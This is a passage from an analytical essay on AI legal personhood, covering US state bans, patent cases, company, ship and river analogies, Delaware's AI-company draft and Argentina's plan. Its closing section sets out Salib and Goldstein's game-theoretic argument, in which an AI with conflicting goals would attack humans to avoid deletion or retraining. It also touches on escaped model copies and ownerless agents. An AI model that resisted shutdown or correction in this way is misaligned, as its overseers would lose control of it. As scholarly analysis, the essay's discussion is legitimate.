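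A state personhood law could not have changed these results, because federal law governs patents and copyrights. Personhood would also not have been enough for Thaler, at least in the patent case. A company is a legal person but cannot be an inventor, because it is not an individual. Thaler also wanted the patents and the copyright for himself, not for his machines. The rulings show how judges read statutes that Congress wrote with human beings in mind. They are much weaker evidence of how a judge would treat a claim that an AI system had rights of its own.

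Britain's Supreme Court reached the same result on DABUS in 2023. It also rejected Thaler's argument that he owned the inventions because he owned the machine. Accession, the rule that gives a cow's owner the calf, applies to physical things that come from other physical things, and inventions are not physical. This reasoning poses a problem for Fagan's proposal to apply accession to agents that other agents create, although he is writing about what the law should be.

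Thaler won twice abroad. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether an invention deserves one. In the same year an Australian judge accepted that an AI system could be an inventor, but an appeal court overruled him in 2022. The Australian case gives some support to legislators who fear that a judge might extend a legal status to AI without consulting them. It also shows that an appeal can reverse such a ruling fairly quickly.

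### What the statutes change

The four statutes have changed little in practice so far, because no judge or official was doing what they forbid. The earlier ones were mainly about rights for animals and nature. When Idaho's House State Affairs Committee introduced the bill, the Associated Press reported that Representative Tammy Nichols wanted to stop people from protecting animals and natural resources by giving them some of the rights of a person (East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*). Liebman records that she also warned her colleagues about orangutans with rights, a tree that owned itself and a robot brothel. The bill in Washington state followed a vote in the city of Everett to give the Snohomish River legal rights. Utah's statute would stop a city council from giving a river such rights. No city appears to have tried to give them to an AI system.

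The Tennessee sponsors did have AI in mind. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites companies that have appointed robots as chief executives, and attempts to run AI systems for public office in Wyoming and abroad. The new definition would help a Tennessee election official refuse to put a program on the ballot. It would not have stopped the Wyoming candidate, because he was a person. He ran for mayor of Cheyenne in 2024 and promised to let a chatbot make his decisions. None of the four statutes obviously prevents an AI system from acting through a company, which remains a legal person even if software makes all its decisions.

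Utah's law may not survive in its present form. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, sued the state, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law is vague and unconstitutional on its face. Rost (2026) describes the suit as a separation-of-powers challenge and says it is still pending. Because the statute deals with animals and AI in a single sentence, a court that struck down the whole section would lift the ban for both.

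Liebman thinks judges should be more willing to decide questions of legal personhood themselves. Courts that refuse to recognise animals as persons have repeatedly told the animals' advocates to ask a legislature instead, and he sees the Idaho and Utah laws as a reason not to expect much from legislatures. He may be right about animals, but recognising an AI system as a person would affect who owns AI systems' earnings and who pays for the damage they cause in thousands of other cases, and a judge hears only from the parties to one case. A legislature is better placed to settle those questions together, even though none of the four legislatures did so.

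### Shifting the blame to software

Sponsors now mainly argue that companies must not be able to blame their software. Maynard says that "AI is a man-made tool" and should have no more rights than a hammer. In Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, he gives the example of a company that blames a self-driving car for a crash rather than taking responsibility. Claggett wants the courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind" (Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025)). The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration, which came from a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026, has a separate principle against using AI as a "liability shield".

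Kalantry explains how legal personhood for AI could shield its maker from liability. When a company harms someone, the victim can normally sue only the company, not its investors. If a self-driving car were a legal person, the victim might likewise have to sue the car, which owns nothing. A legislature could require the car to carry insurance, but its maker might buy too little, and the maker would always have more money than it had set aside for claims. Courts can hold the owners of a sham company liable, but they rarely do.

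This is a good argument against giving AI systems the kind of personhood that protects a company's shareholders, but it does not apply to every kind. An employer still has to pay if its delivery driver runs someone over at work, even though the driver is a legal person. Katherine Forrest, a lawyer quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, makes the related point that liability can in some circumstances pass from one legal person up to another that owns it. A legislature could make an AI system a legal person and keep its developer fully liable, because it can write the rules about liability separately.

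Denying legal personhood to AI does not in itself make anyone liable for the harm it causes, and none of the four enacted statutes assigns that liability. Maynard said that his bill would ensure that companies were responsible for what their chatbots told children, but BillTrack50's summary of the bill lists only the denial of personhood and an exception for existing entities. OpenAI's agents were not legal persons in July 2026, yet former prosecutors still doubted that prosecutors could convict the company. California's AB 316, which stops a defendant from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, does more for a victim than all four personhood statutes together. Ohio's bill is also better than those statutes in this respect because it specifies who is responsible for the harm. That may be one reason TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, testified against it.

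The statutes are meant to keep humans responsible, but in criminal law they could slightly strengthen the defence of someone whose AI commits a crime. If the woman's copy hacked a company in Tennessee, the new definition would make it even harder to convict her as an accomplice, though a victim could still sue her.

The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) gives another of Maynard's reasons: to keep anyone from using AI "to claim legal standing". The statutes are much better suited to this purpose. A person who believed that an AI system had rights might sue in its name to stop a developer from shutting it down, and an Idaho court could now reject the suit because state law denies AI legal personhood.

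### Deciding about consciousness by vote

Rost objects that these laws settle a scientific question. He counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws declaring that AI cannot have "consciousness, legal personhood, or moral status", but this description groups together quite different laws. The four enacted statutes do not mention consciousness, and they leave open whether an AI system can suffer, just as property law leaves open whether a dog can. Rost's objection applies to Ohio's bill and Missouri's HB 1769, which declare AI systems non-sentient.

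It is persuasive against those two. Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But he cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within ten years, and he notes that Anthropic calls its model's moral status "deeply uncertain". When a reporter asked Claggett how he could be sure, he appealed to the belief that God made human beings in his own image. Many people who share that belief also think that animals feel pain, so they cannot infer from it whether a machine could feel pain.

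The declaration that AI is nonsentient is also unnecessary, because the bans on AI marriage, management and ownership would work just as well without it. Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, observe that the law bars people from marrying animals without declaring that animals have no feelings. The declaration would mainly matter if Ohio later wanted to protect AI systems from cruelty, because the legislature would first have to explain how a nonsentient thing could suffer.

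They are less convincing about medical implants, where they suggest that the bill's broad definition of AI might stop a veteran with an AI-driven limb from marrying. The bill denies legal status to the AI system, not to the person who uses it, and its definition of a person includes every natural person. The broad definition is a problem elsewhere in the bill, because it seems to cover even an ordinary chess program, whose owner would have to comply with the bill's rules on risk.

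Rost also fears that official declarations will discourage research. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from spending money to promote gun control. Gun research remained legal, but Rost reports that funding for it fell by 96 per cent. He admits that the AI bills don't affect research funding, but the comparison is even weaker than that suggests. Congress also cut the agency's budget by the amount it had been spending on gun research, and scientists who study AI consciousness mostly don't depend on the Ohio legislature for funding.

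### People, embryos and companies

Kalantry objects that the Idaho and Utah sponsors define a person by genes. Both states have laws that treat embryos as human beings for purposes such as homicide, and she argues that the same idea lies behind their refusal to recognise AI. AI systems, unlike embryos, are not genetically human. But neither are companies, and both states still treat companies as persons. Utah's sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, told a Senate committee that his bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it" (Liebman), but the bill's definition of legal personhood includes the rights of companies.

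This shows that the sponsors' explanation is poor, but the statutes could still be right. A legislature needs no theory about genes to treat companies as persons because that is useful and refuse to treat AI systems as persons because it expects trouble. Nichols told Kalantry, for example, that AI personhood would cause confusion in courts and contracts. Liebman's claim that the laws clash with the leading theories of personhood has a similar weakness. On the dominant theory, anything can be a legal person if the law gives it rights or duties, but that doesn't settle what the law should make a person.

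Kalantry agrees with the legislators that AI systems should not be persons today. She relies on a framework by the legal scholar Jessica Berg, in which personhood depends on whether an entity has interests that matter morally and whether recognising it would benefit people and society. Her answer could therefore change if AI systems changed. The more serious complaint about basing a law on the genetic theory is that it rules out personhood for AI systems however much they change.

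### Repeal and review

Each legislature can repeal its law by an ordinary vote, so Rost's claim that every one of these laws closes the question permanently is wrong if taken literally. Idaho enacted its law only 30 days after the bill was introduced (FastDemocracy's *H 720* (2022)). Utah's statute forbids even the Legislature to grant personhood, but one legislature generally cannot bind the next, so a later act granting it would prevail. In North Dakota and Tennessee, a new statute could define "person" differently for its own purposes.

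Repeal may take a long time. AI systems cannot vote or lobby for it, their owners may not want it, and legislatures leave many old laws in place because nobody gets round to removing them. Until the Idaho and Utah laws are repealed, state courts there would have to refuse an AI system personhood even if they heard excellent evidence that it could suffer.

Alexander and Simon therefore want Ohio to build in periodic review. As an example they recommend the model law on brain death, the Uniform Determination of Death Act. The Act is a few lines long and defines death but leaves the tests to "accepted medical standards", so doctors can improve them without a new statute. Alexander and Simon wrongly describe it as a detailed list of scientific indicators that experts frequently update. The Act's approach is a good way to write a law about a developing science, but there is no accepted standard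 yet for consciousness in machines.

Rost suggests two other devices. The first is an expiry date, perhaps after ten years, unless the legislature renews the law. The sponsors would lose very little if the legislature forgot to renew it, because AI systems would still be things under ordinary law, as they are in the other 46 states. The second is a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies reports that the science has materially changed. This review would be better timed than a fixed expiry date, but it would happen only if the scientists chose to take up the question.

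He also praises Britain for appointing a committee on animal sentience rather than legislating which species qualify, but Parliament did both. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses, and decapod crustaceans such as crabs and lobsters, and it lets ministers add other invertebrates by regulation. The committee reports on whether the government has taken those animals' welfare into account. An American state could use a similar arrangement to decide when an AI system needs protection, while leaving any decision about personhood to the legislature.

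## Legal persons that are not human, and how AI could join them

A legislature that wanted to give AI systems some legal personality could draw on existing law for other non-human entities. Courts already let people sue companies and ships, and New Zealand has made a river a legal person. Each of these entities needs someone to act for it and a source of money to pay its debts.

### Companies

A company pays its debts from its own funds, and humans act for it. Delaware's corporation law requires every director to be a natural person, and British law requires at least one. Directors who break the law can lose their own money or go to prison, so they have a reason to make the company obey the law even though nobody can imprison the company.

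The law professor Simon Chesterman sets out three theories of the company in *From Slaves to Synths?*. A company may be shorthand for a group of people who agree to act together, a creation of the state, or something with some independent reality. He thinks the comparison with AI fails because people can ultimately trace a company's decisions to human beings, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers. This argument is good under the first theory but much weaker under the second, because a state that can create a person by statute can create one with no human members. Chesterman accepts that states could do this for AI, but objects that it would be unwise.

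A legislature could easily copy some of the company's features for an AI system. It could require a fund to pay claims and a registered name and address where a victim could send a lawsuit, but it could not reproduce the fear of prison that a company's director has.

*Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Pasquale, 2024) agrees that companies are the best comparison but treats this as a reason to refuse AI legal personhood. It argues that the main effect of corporate rights has been to weaken workers, consumers and voters. That seems too strong, since the same rights let ordinary people invest in railways and hospitals. But it is a fair warning that AI developers might be the ones to benefit if they could put a new legal person between themselves and the people they harm.

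### Ships

A ship that damages a pier in Houston may belong to a shell company in Panama whose owners nobody can identify. American law lets the pier's owner sue the ship itself. A marshal arrests the ship and holds it in port. The shipowner usually posts a bond to get it back. If nobody comes forward, the court can sell the ship and pay the pier's owner from the proceeds.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, by Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard, argues that none of this makes the ship a person. The procedure gives a court authority over a thing, so that the court's ruling binds everyone with an interest in it. The American government once brought a case against packages of "Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness" without anyone concluding that the powders had rights. English law is similar. In 1998 the House of Lords treated a claim against a ship as a claim against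 its owners.

American law is less clear-cut. In *The China* (1868), the Supreme Court held a ship liable for a collision caused by a pilot the law required it to take on board. The Court later held that a shipowner would not be personally liable for such a pilot's mistake. A ship could therefore be liable when its owner was not, so it bore at least one of the legal burdens of a person.

Leibo and colleagues want to use the same device against ownerless AI agents, by letting courts seize an agent's operating funds and "arrest" its software. Seizing the funds would work well if a court could get the key to the agent's wallet. Arresting the software is harder. A ship is in one place and worth a lot, but an arrested agent may have other copies running, and if it runs on open weights, a buyer could download the same weights for free.

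It would work better against an escaped copy of a closed model. The developer would have to come to court quickly, because a public sale of the weights would destroy its trade secret. A court could also stop the copy on the woman's server without deciding whether she had committed a crime. But legislators would have to create the procedure first, because a private claim against a ship depends on special rights that maritime law gives creditors and victims, and no equivalent appears to exist for software.

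### The Whanganui River

New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, as part of a settlement with local Māori after more than a century of dispute. The statute calls it Te Awa Tupua, a living whole that runs from the mountains to the sea. Two guardians act for it together. Māori groups with interests in the river nominate one and the government nominates the other. The government also provided a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health.

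The guardians can defend the river in court, but it is less clear who should pay when a river causes harm. In the same year, an Indian court declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons. The state government appealed, partly because it feared that flood victims would sue it, and India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling.

Leibo and colleagues use the Whanganui River as a model for AI systems that people might want to protect. They imagine a family that has spent decades talking to an AI system trained on a dead matriarch's diaries, messages and videos. Her great-grandchildren might come to see it as an ancestor and feel they owe it care, as local Māori feel they owe the river.

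The river's guardians speak for it because it cannot speak, but such an AI system could publicly disagree with its guardians. A company would probably also run the system and charge for access to it. If the company could retrain the system, it could change what the ancestor wanted.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* argues that the legal person in such cases is an organisation connected with a group of humans, not the river itself, because no parliament can legislate a river into or out of existence. New Zealand's statute is written as though the Whanganui River were the person. The difference hardly matters in practice for the river, since the same two people act for it either way, but it would matter a great deal for an AI system. If the legal person were only the organisation around the AI, the guardians could replace the model with a better one without changing the legal person,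 whereas if the model were the person, replacing it might end that person's life.

### A company with no members

AI systems may not need a new kind of legal person if they can take over an old one. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American company law already allows this. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible and popular type of business whose owners are called members. It has four steps:

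1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She writes an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, under which the company must do whatever a particular algorithm decides.
3. She gives the company the money and the computer accounts that the algorithm needs.
4. She resigns, having written into the agreement that the company will carry on without her.

The last step is the controversial one. Under a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. The statute lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and this one is not among them, so Bayern concludes that the agreement can override it. The algorithm is still not a legal person, but it now controls what one does, and no owner can overrule it. In case a court rejects this step, Bayern offers a fallback in which two LLCs own each other,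 so that each has a member.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied in 2018 that the statutes do not allow it when read as a whole. Bayern has the stronger argument about the list, but Scherer is probably right about what a judge would do. Legislators allowed an LLC to survive briefly without members so that, for example, a dead owner's family could sort out the business. It would be surprising if they had also abolished the need for owners without saying so. An agreement with no members also has nobody to enforce it, so no owner could sue if the algorithm gave away all the company's money.

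Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, thought the method would work and was alarmed by it. He argued that companies without people would be most useful to criminals, because the police would have nobody to arrest, and that states competing for company fees would be slow to ban them. No court appears to have decided who is right. One practical objection has weakened since Bayern first wrote. A state can dissolve a company that fails to file reports, pay fees or answer letters, and in 2014 no algorithm could reliably do those things.

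The woman with the server would gain little from such a company. It could hold the server account and pay the bill, but it would have no right to the developer's weights, and she would still be responsible for her own earlier acts.

### Whether a state ban would stop it

The four state laws against AI personhood do not restrict companies, so they would probably not stop Bayern's method. A state could block it by amending its LLC statute to require every LLC to have a human owner somewhere in its chain of ownership.

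An Idaho court would still have difficulty refusing to recognise a memberless company from another state just because software controlled it. Gervais and Nay (2023), in *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law*, point to the internal affairs doctrine, under which American courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about how it governs itself. If a single state allowed companies run by AI, they could therefore operate nationwide.

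The doctrine covers who runs a company, not what the company does to other people. Idaho could still make the company pay damages for a hack, or require it to name a human contact before doing business there. Ohio's bill would go further and void the appointment of an AI system as a manager, but applying that to another state's company would likely be challenged in court. Only Congress could easily set one rule for the whole country.

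### Delaware's AI companies

Delaware matters more than most states because in 2022 it was home to 68 per cent of the Fortune 500, according to Fasken's *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The “AI Corporation”* (2026). In July 2026 its secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay announced in Fortune (2026) a plan for an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Nay had co-written the article about memberless LLCs and now runs Norm Ai, a legal software firm. An AI agent would manage the AIC, which could own property, sue and be sued. At the end of November nobody had introduced the bill, which was on hold until the legislature's return in January 2027.

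The Delaware House of Representatives' draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would block both of Bayern's routes. An AIC would need exactly one member, either a human or an ordinary Delaware business, and would dissolve if it had none. One AIC could not own another. The member could dissolve the company at any time. AICs would operate only in a 30-month trial, and applicants would have to swear that they could shut the agent down.

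The AIC would normally pay its own debts. The member would be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it let the AIC do business that the member should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. Otherwise, the member would not be liable if the AIC had adequate capital when it acted.

It is unclear how much protection this gives. Suppose an AIC with $1 million hacks a hospital and does $50 million of damage. Under one section, the AIC's debts are its own. Another requires the member to add enough money to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, which includes having more assets than liabilities, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, the second section would let the hospital collect the other $49 million from the member, leaving very little protection, which the drafters presumably did not intend. The law professor Andrew Baker expects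 "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*. He will be right if the courts prefer the first section and the required capital is low.

Patibanda-Sanchez says the state is trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. David Hoffman, another law professor, calls the idea "a solution in search of a problem" (WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*). He has a point, since an ordinary LLC with a human owner can already let software make its decisions. The draft's main advantage over an ordinary LLC is that it requires minimum capital and a record of everything the agent does.

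A less noticed section presumes that an AI agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. This could help close the accomplice gap, because an AIC would be a legal person with presumed intent. If an AIC hacked somebody, a prosecutor could argue that it was an offender and that a human who helped it was an accomplice. But the section belongs to a chapter of company law and would not necessarily apply under federal hacking law. The Supreme Court has also restricted presumptions of intent in criminal trials since 1979. The section would be more useful to a victim who sued for damages.

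### Argentina's non-human corporation

President Javier Milei of Argentina described a "non-human corporation" in June 2026, after sending a draft bill to Congress. According to Daily Maverick's *The vexed spectre of awarding legal personhood to AI* (2026), AI agents or robots would own and operate the company, and human shareholders would be allowed but not required.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that no human would be accountable and that the threat of prison would not deter a machine. Milei answered that personhood would make AI agents easier to govern, because the authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them. Those penalties would help govern an agent that has all its assets in the company and is trying to keep trading. Dissolution would be much less of a deterrent to an agent that could move its money and start again under another name.

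The bill may also be milder than the announcement. Lopušek reports in a Slovak blog post, *Neľudská osoba*, that the bill still requires a human administrator and keeps directors liable. A personal blog is a weak source for Argentine law, but if he is right, Argentina's plan is closer to Delaware's than either Milei or Harari suggested.

### Europe's electronic persons

Nearly a decade earlier, in February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". This was one of several options for the long term, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

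Chesterman, like Kalantry, objects that a machine that owns nothing cannot pay its victims. Insurance or a fund would solve this, but victims could then claim directly from the insurer or fund, so the machine's personhood would add very little.

More than 150 experts opposed the proposal in an open letter in April 2018. They argued that a status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights, and that one modelled on companies implied that people directed the robot. They also thought that Parliament had overrated what robots could do. The Commission left electronic personhood out of the AI strategy it published that month. In 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems have no legal personality, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its duties on people and companies. AI has since become more capable, which weakens the objection about robots' abilities, but the other objections do not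 depend on what the machines can do.

### A bundle of duties, or a choice between two kinds of person

Scholars who favour some kind of personhood disagree about whether a legislature can give an AI system only part of it. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think it can and should. They draw on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that property is a bundle of separate rights, so someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. In the same way, a legislature could make an AI system liable to sanctions without giving it a vote, or let it make contracts without deciding whether it is conscious. The system would need an "address", their term for a stable name by which others could find it and hold it to its duties.

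The bundle view of personhood fits the history of the law well. An arrested ship has a burden and almost no rights, while the Whanganui River received personhood mainly for its protection. However, Leibo and colleagues also claim that communities confer all personhood, including moral personhood. That view makes it hard to explain what was wrong with a community that denied the personhood of the people it enslaved. Most of us want to say that the community was mistaken about those people, not that it had chosen an unhelpful arrangement. A reader can therefore accept the bundle view as an account of law but reject it for morality.

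Alexander, Simon and Pinard think that mixed arrangements will make the law incoherent. They distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates and can abolish, from natural persons, whom the law merely recognises. Natural persons have what the United Nations calls a legal identity, which a government records at birth and retires at death, and which brings rights to life, due process and freedom from slavery. They think treating AI systems as objects is adequate for now, but tentatively favour legal identity for some future systems. They worry about what will happen when people want to marry their companion robots, leave them money or set them free, because nobody can do these things with an object.

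A legislature could still refuse to give AI systems a legal identity. Dogs act with purpose and their owners love them, yet the law does not let a dog inherit a house, and few people find this incoherent. The case for legal identity therefore depends on whether an AI system has the kind of nature that the law ought to recognise, which consistency between legal rules cannot settle. Registering an AI system's birth would also be difficult, because the system can run as a thousand copies. Critics worry that such rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system, but Alexander and Simon (2026) deny this in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*.

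### Agents without owners

Chesterman would leave AI systems legally as things for now. He wants developers to make their systems traceable, supervise them strictly and set money aside for the harm they might do. He fears that personhood would let engineers build autonomous systems and then disclaim control of them. Blycha and colleagues warn that the alternative, strict liability, would discourage companies from using agents at all unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

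Chesterman's proposal works only when somebody is there to carry out the duties. He compares an algorithm's mistake to the slip of a pen, which binds the writer and not the pen. But nobody can find the person behind Lucy, the hypothetical agent with its own server and wallet. Chesterman could fairly answer that making Lucy a legal person would not help its victims either unless it had money.

Lucy's inventor, Lopez, thinks the law should prepare for agents like her. He opposes destroying such agents on sight. He also opposes waiting until scientists know whether they are sentient, because philosophers have failed for nearly 400 years to prove that even other people are. He proposes a credit system for AI agents. Credit records are useful because they let strangers judge a borrower by past conduct. A cloud provider that had never heard of Lucy could check whether she had paid her bills and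 kept out of other people's computers, and could refuse to serve her if she had not. The provider would not need to know who made her or whether she could feel anything.

Credit records work for humans largely because a person has one body and can't easily take on a new identity. Lucy could abandon a bad record by copying herself under a new name. The system would have to discourage new identities, perhaps by requiring a deposit or by treating every agent without a history as a poor risk. That would protect suppliers, but it would also push honest new agents to rely on a human helper's good credit. A credit record also doesn't compensate victims, so they would still need something like the ship's arrest to reach Lucy's money. Salib and Goldstein would go further than Lopez and give AI systems legal rights to prevent conflict with humans.

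### The Rights Monster

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, oppose all of these routes. They argue that human personhood rests on a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes strong good and bad experiences. They think present AI systems are unlikely to be conscious. Even if the systems were conscious, they argue, the experience would be of the wrong kind, especially now that the leading systems work in swarms, with no single lasting subject to hold a right.

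This argument is more careful than declaring machines non-sentient by statute, because it rests on reasons that evidence could overturn. But it relies heavily on the idea of a lasting self. If a short-lived copy could suffer terribly for an hour, it would be odd to ignore its suffering because it was not the same subject the next day. The argument therefore supports denying such a system the right to vote or own land better than it supports the claim that nobody owes it anything.

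One argument against corporate personhood is about control. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, warns that American companies have gained many of the rights of persons, including the right to spend money on elections, and that an AI system running a company would inherit these rights and could use them to argue for more. People sympathise with chatbots far more readily than with companies, and a chatbot can plead its own case. If AI systems ever won the right to vote, they could outnumber human voters by copying themselves.

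"Inherit" is too strong a word for Delaware's plan, because a company's rights belong to the company, and a manager who spends its money on a campaign does so on its behalf. The AIC's member could stop the spending by dissolving the company. Hoel's warning is much more persuasive about a company with no members, where nobody could intervene and the difference between the company's rights and the agent's would hardly matter. One of his readers replied that the mistake was giving companies so many rights. If that is right, a legislature could limit election spending by AI-run companies and still let them sign contracts and pay damages.

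Hoel and Aguirre recommend that a natural person control every AI system, that developers register their systems, and that courts be able to read how the systems reached their decisions. They also want developers to build networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that nobody wrongs a machine by denying it personhood. The control rule would forbid Bayern's company. Delaware could partly meet the rule by requiring a named human behind every member and giving that person the power to overrule the agent. The present draft does not clearly provide that power, beyond the option of dissolving the company.

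## The safety argument for giving AI contract and property rights

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein base their case for AI rights on human safety. In the Virginia Law Review, they argue that treating capable AI systems as property will push humans and machines into a ruinous conflict, and that letting the systems make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them could prevent it. Unlike many arguments for AI rights, which start from what AI systems might feel, this one depends only on how the systems behave, so it applies even to a machine that feels nothing.

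The argument concerns AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and are roughly as capable as humans, with a wide margin either way. It excludes much weaker systems because people can switch them off, and much stronger ones because they could overpower humanity whatever their legal status.

### Why each side would attack

In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties who each act in their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the usual example, the police question two accomplices separately and offer each a shorter sentence for informing on the other. Each is better off informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

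Salib and Goldstein think that present law gives humans and AI systems reason to act against each other. A developer owns its system and may delete or retrain it. If the system pursues unwanted goals, the developer has good reason to do so, because a more obedient replacement would be worth more. The system cannot achieve its goals once it is gone, so it has reason to resist. Police and courts would back the owner, so a system that resisted would face many more people than the developer's staff. The developer benefits from shutting the system down, but the system's resistance could endanger everyone.

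In their model, each side can attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting the system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by doing anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. A limited attack invites retaliation, so an attacker tries to win permanently. The payoffs are in arbitrary units.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
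| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans leave the AI alone, it gets 3,000 by ignoring them and 5,000 by attacking. If they attack, it gets nothing by ignoring them and 1,000 by attacking. The AI therefore attacks in either case, and so do the humans, whose payoffs are the same. Together they get 2,000, when they could have had 6,000 by leaving each other alone.

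Only the order of the numbers matters. It reflects four assumptions: a winner gains the loser's resources, fighting destroys some of them, attacking is better than being attacked, and a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. The order would change if fighting were so destructive that attacking a peaceful neighbour left a side worse off than keeping the peace. Each side would then attack only out of fear that the other would. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge such alternatives and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Choosing the hardest case is a fair way to test a remedy, but it is weak support for their claim that conflict is the default.

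Threatening the AI with punishment would not help in this model. A system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

### A right not to be harmed

An obvious first step would be to give AI systems a right not to be deleted or needlessly retrained. In the model, humans then exploit the AI instead of destroying it. If the AI obeys, its payoff is 1,500 and the humans' is 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by rebelling, and the humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so neither side would gain by changing course. This grim peace depends on the humans continuing to exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it would gain most by attacking them.

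It is also fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right can satisfy both sides, because humans must give up more than 1,000 to stop the AI from rebelling, which leaves them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that the AI would trust the right to last. Everything the right gives the AI is taken from humans, so they will be tempted to repeal it, especially if they expect the AI to grow stronger and want to attack it first. An AI that foresees the repeal will attack before it happens.

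### How trade changes the payoffs

A contract is different because both sides gain from it. Suppose a drug company with spare computers wants a vaccine design, and an AI system wants computing time for a project of its own. Using Salib and Goldstein's numbers, each gets a payoff of 3 if both keep their word and 1 if there is no deal. But if the company takes the design and withholds the computing time, it gets 5 and the AI gets 0. The AI could likewise use the computers and deliver no design. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a court can solve it by making whichever side breaks the contract pay damages and costs.

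| | No court enforces the deal | A court enforces the deal |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep their word** | 3 each | 3 each |
| **One side cheats** | Cheat 5, other side 0 | 2 each |
| **Both cheat** | 1 each | 1 each |

With a court to enforce the bargain, keeping it is best whatever the other side does. Keeping it yields 3 rather than 2 if the other side is honest, and 2 rather than 1 if the other side isn't.

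At present no court would enforce the company's promise to the AI, and the AI's owner could forbid the deal or take the proceeds. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned. It would also need a right to sue anyone who deliberately damaged it, because otherwise a customer could threaten it instead of making an offer. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portugal, where the Inquisition took the property of rich merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners grew reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants because they could not recover a loan once the debtor was in prison.

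Humans and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, since a serious breach might leave no court to enforce it. They can make many small contracts instead. If a successful surprise attack brings 5,000 but can happen only once, and each deal brings 3, then a side that expects at least 1,667 deals gains more by keeping the peace, because those deals bring 5,001 in total.

Salib and Goldstein's arithmetic leaves out discounting (counting a later gain as worth less than an immediate one). They say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were necessary, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each deal counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, perhaps because the relationship might end at any time, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000, compared with 5,000 for attacking. Trade is worth more than attacking only if the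 discount is below 0.06 per cent a deal. Parties that make thousands of deals a day could easily meet that condition. Parties that trade once a week would have to discount by no more than about 3 per cent a year, and a side that fears the other will soon overtake it will discount far more steeply.

The model also oddly leaves an attacker's earlier earnings out of her total. In a three-round game in the article's appendix, a surprise attack pays 10 and each honest deal pays 4, so three deals bring 12. Someone who attacks in the last round ends up with only 10, but if she could keep the 8 from the first two deals, she would have 18. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation requires a series of rounds with no fixed end, which removes the temptation to attack in a known last round. But even in an endless series, trade makes both sides richer and therefore more worth robbing, while the model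 keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000.

Trade doesn't remove the bad outcome either, because if humans are about to attack, the AI still does better to attack than to wait. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each wants to cooperate if the others will. If the AI thinks humans are as likely to attack as to trade, attacking is worth 3,000 on average. Trading is then the better choice only if it would bring more than 6,000 when humans trade too, which takes over 2,000 deals.

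Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be far larger than that. They also think that granting the rights early would show AI systems what humans intend. The signal would be convincing because humans would be giving up the chance to take everything a weak system produces.

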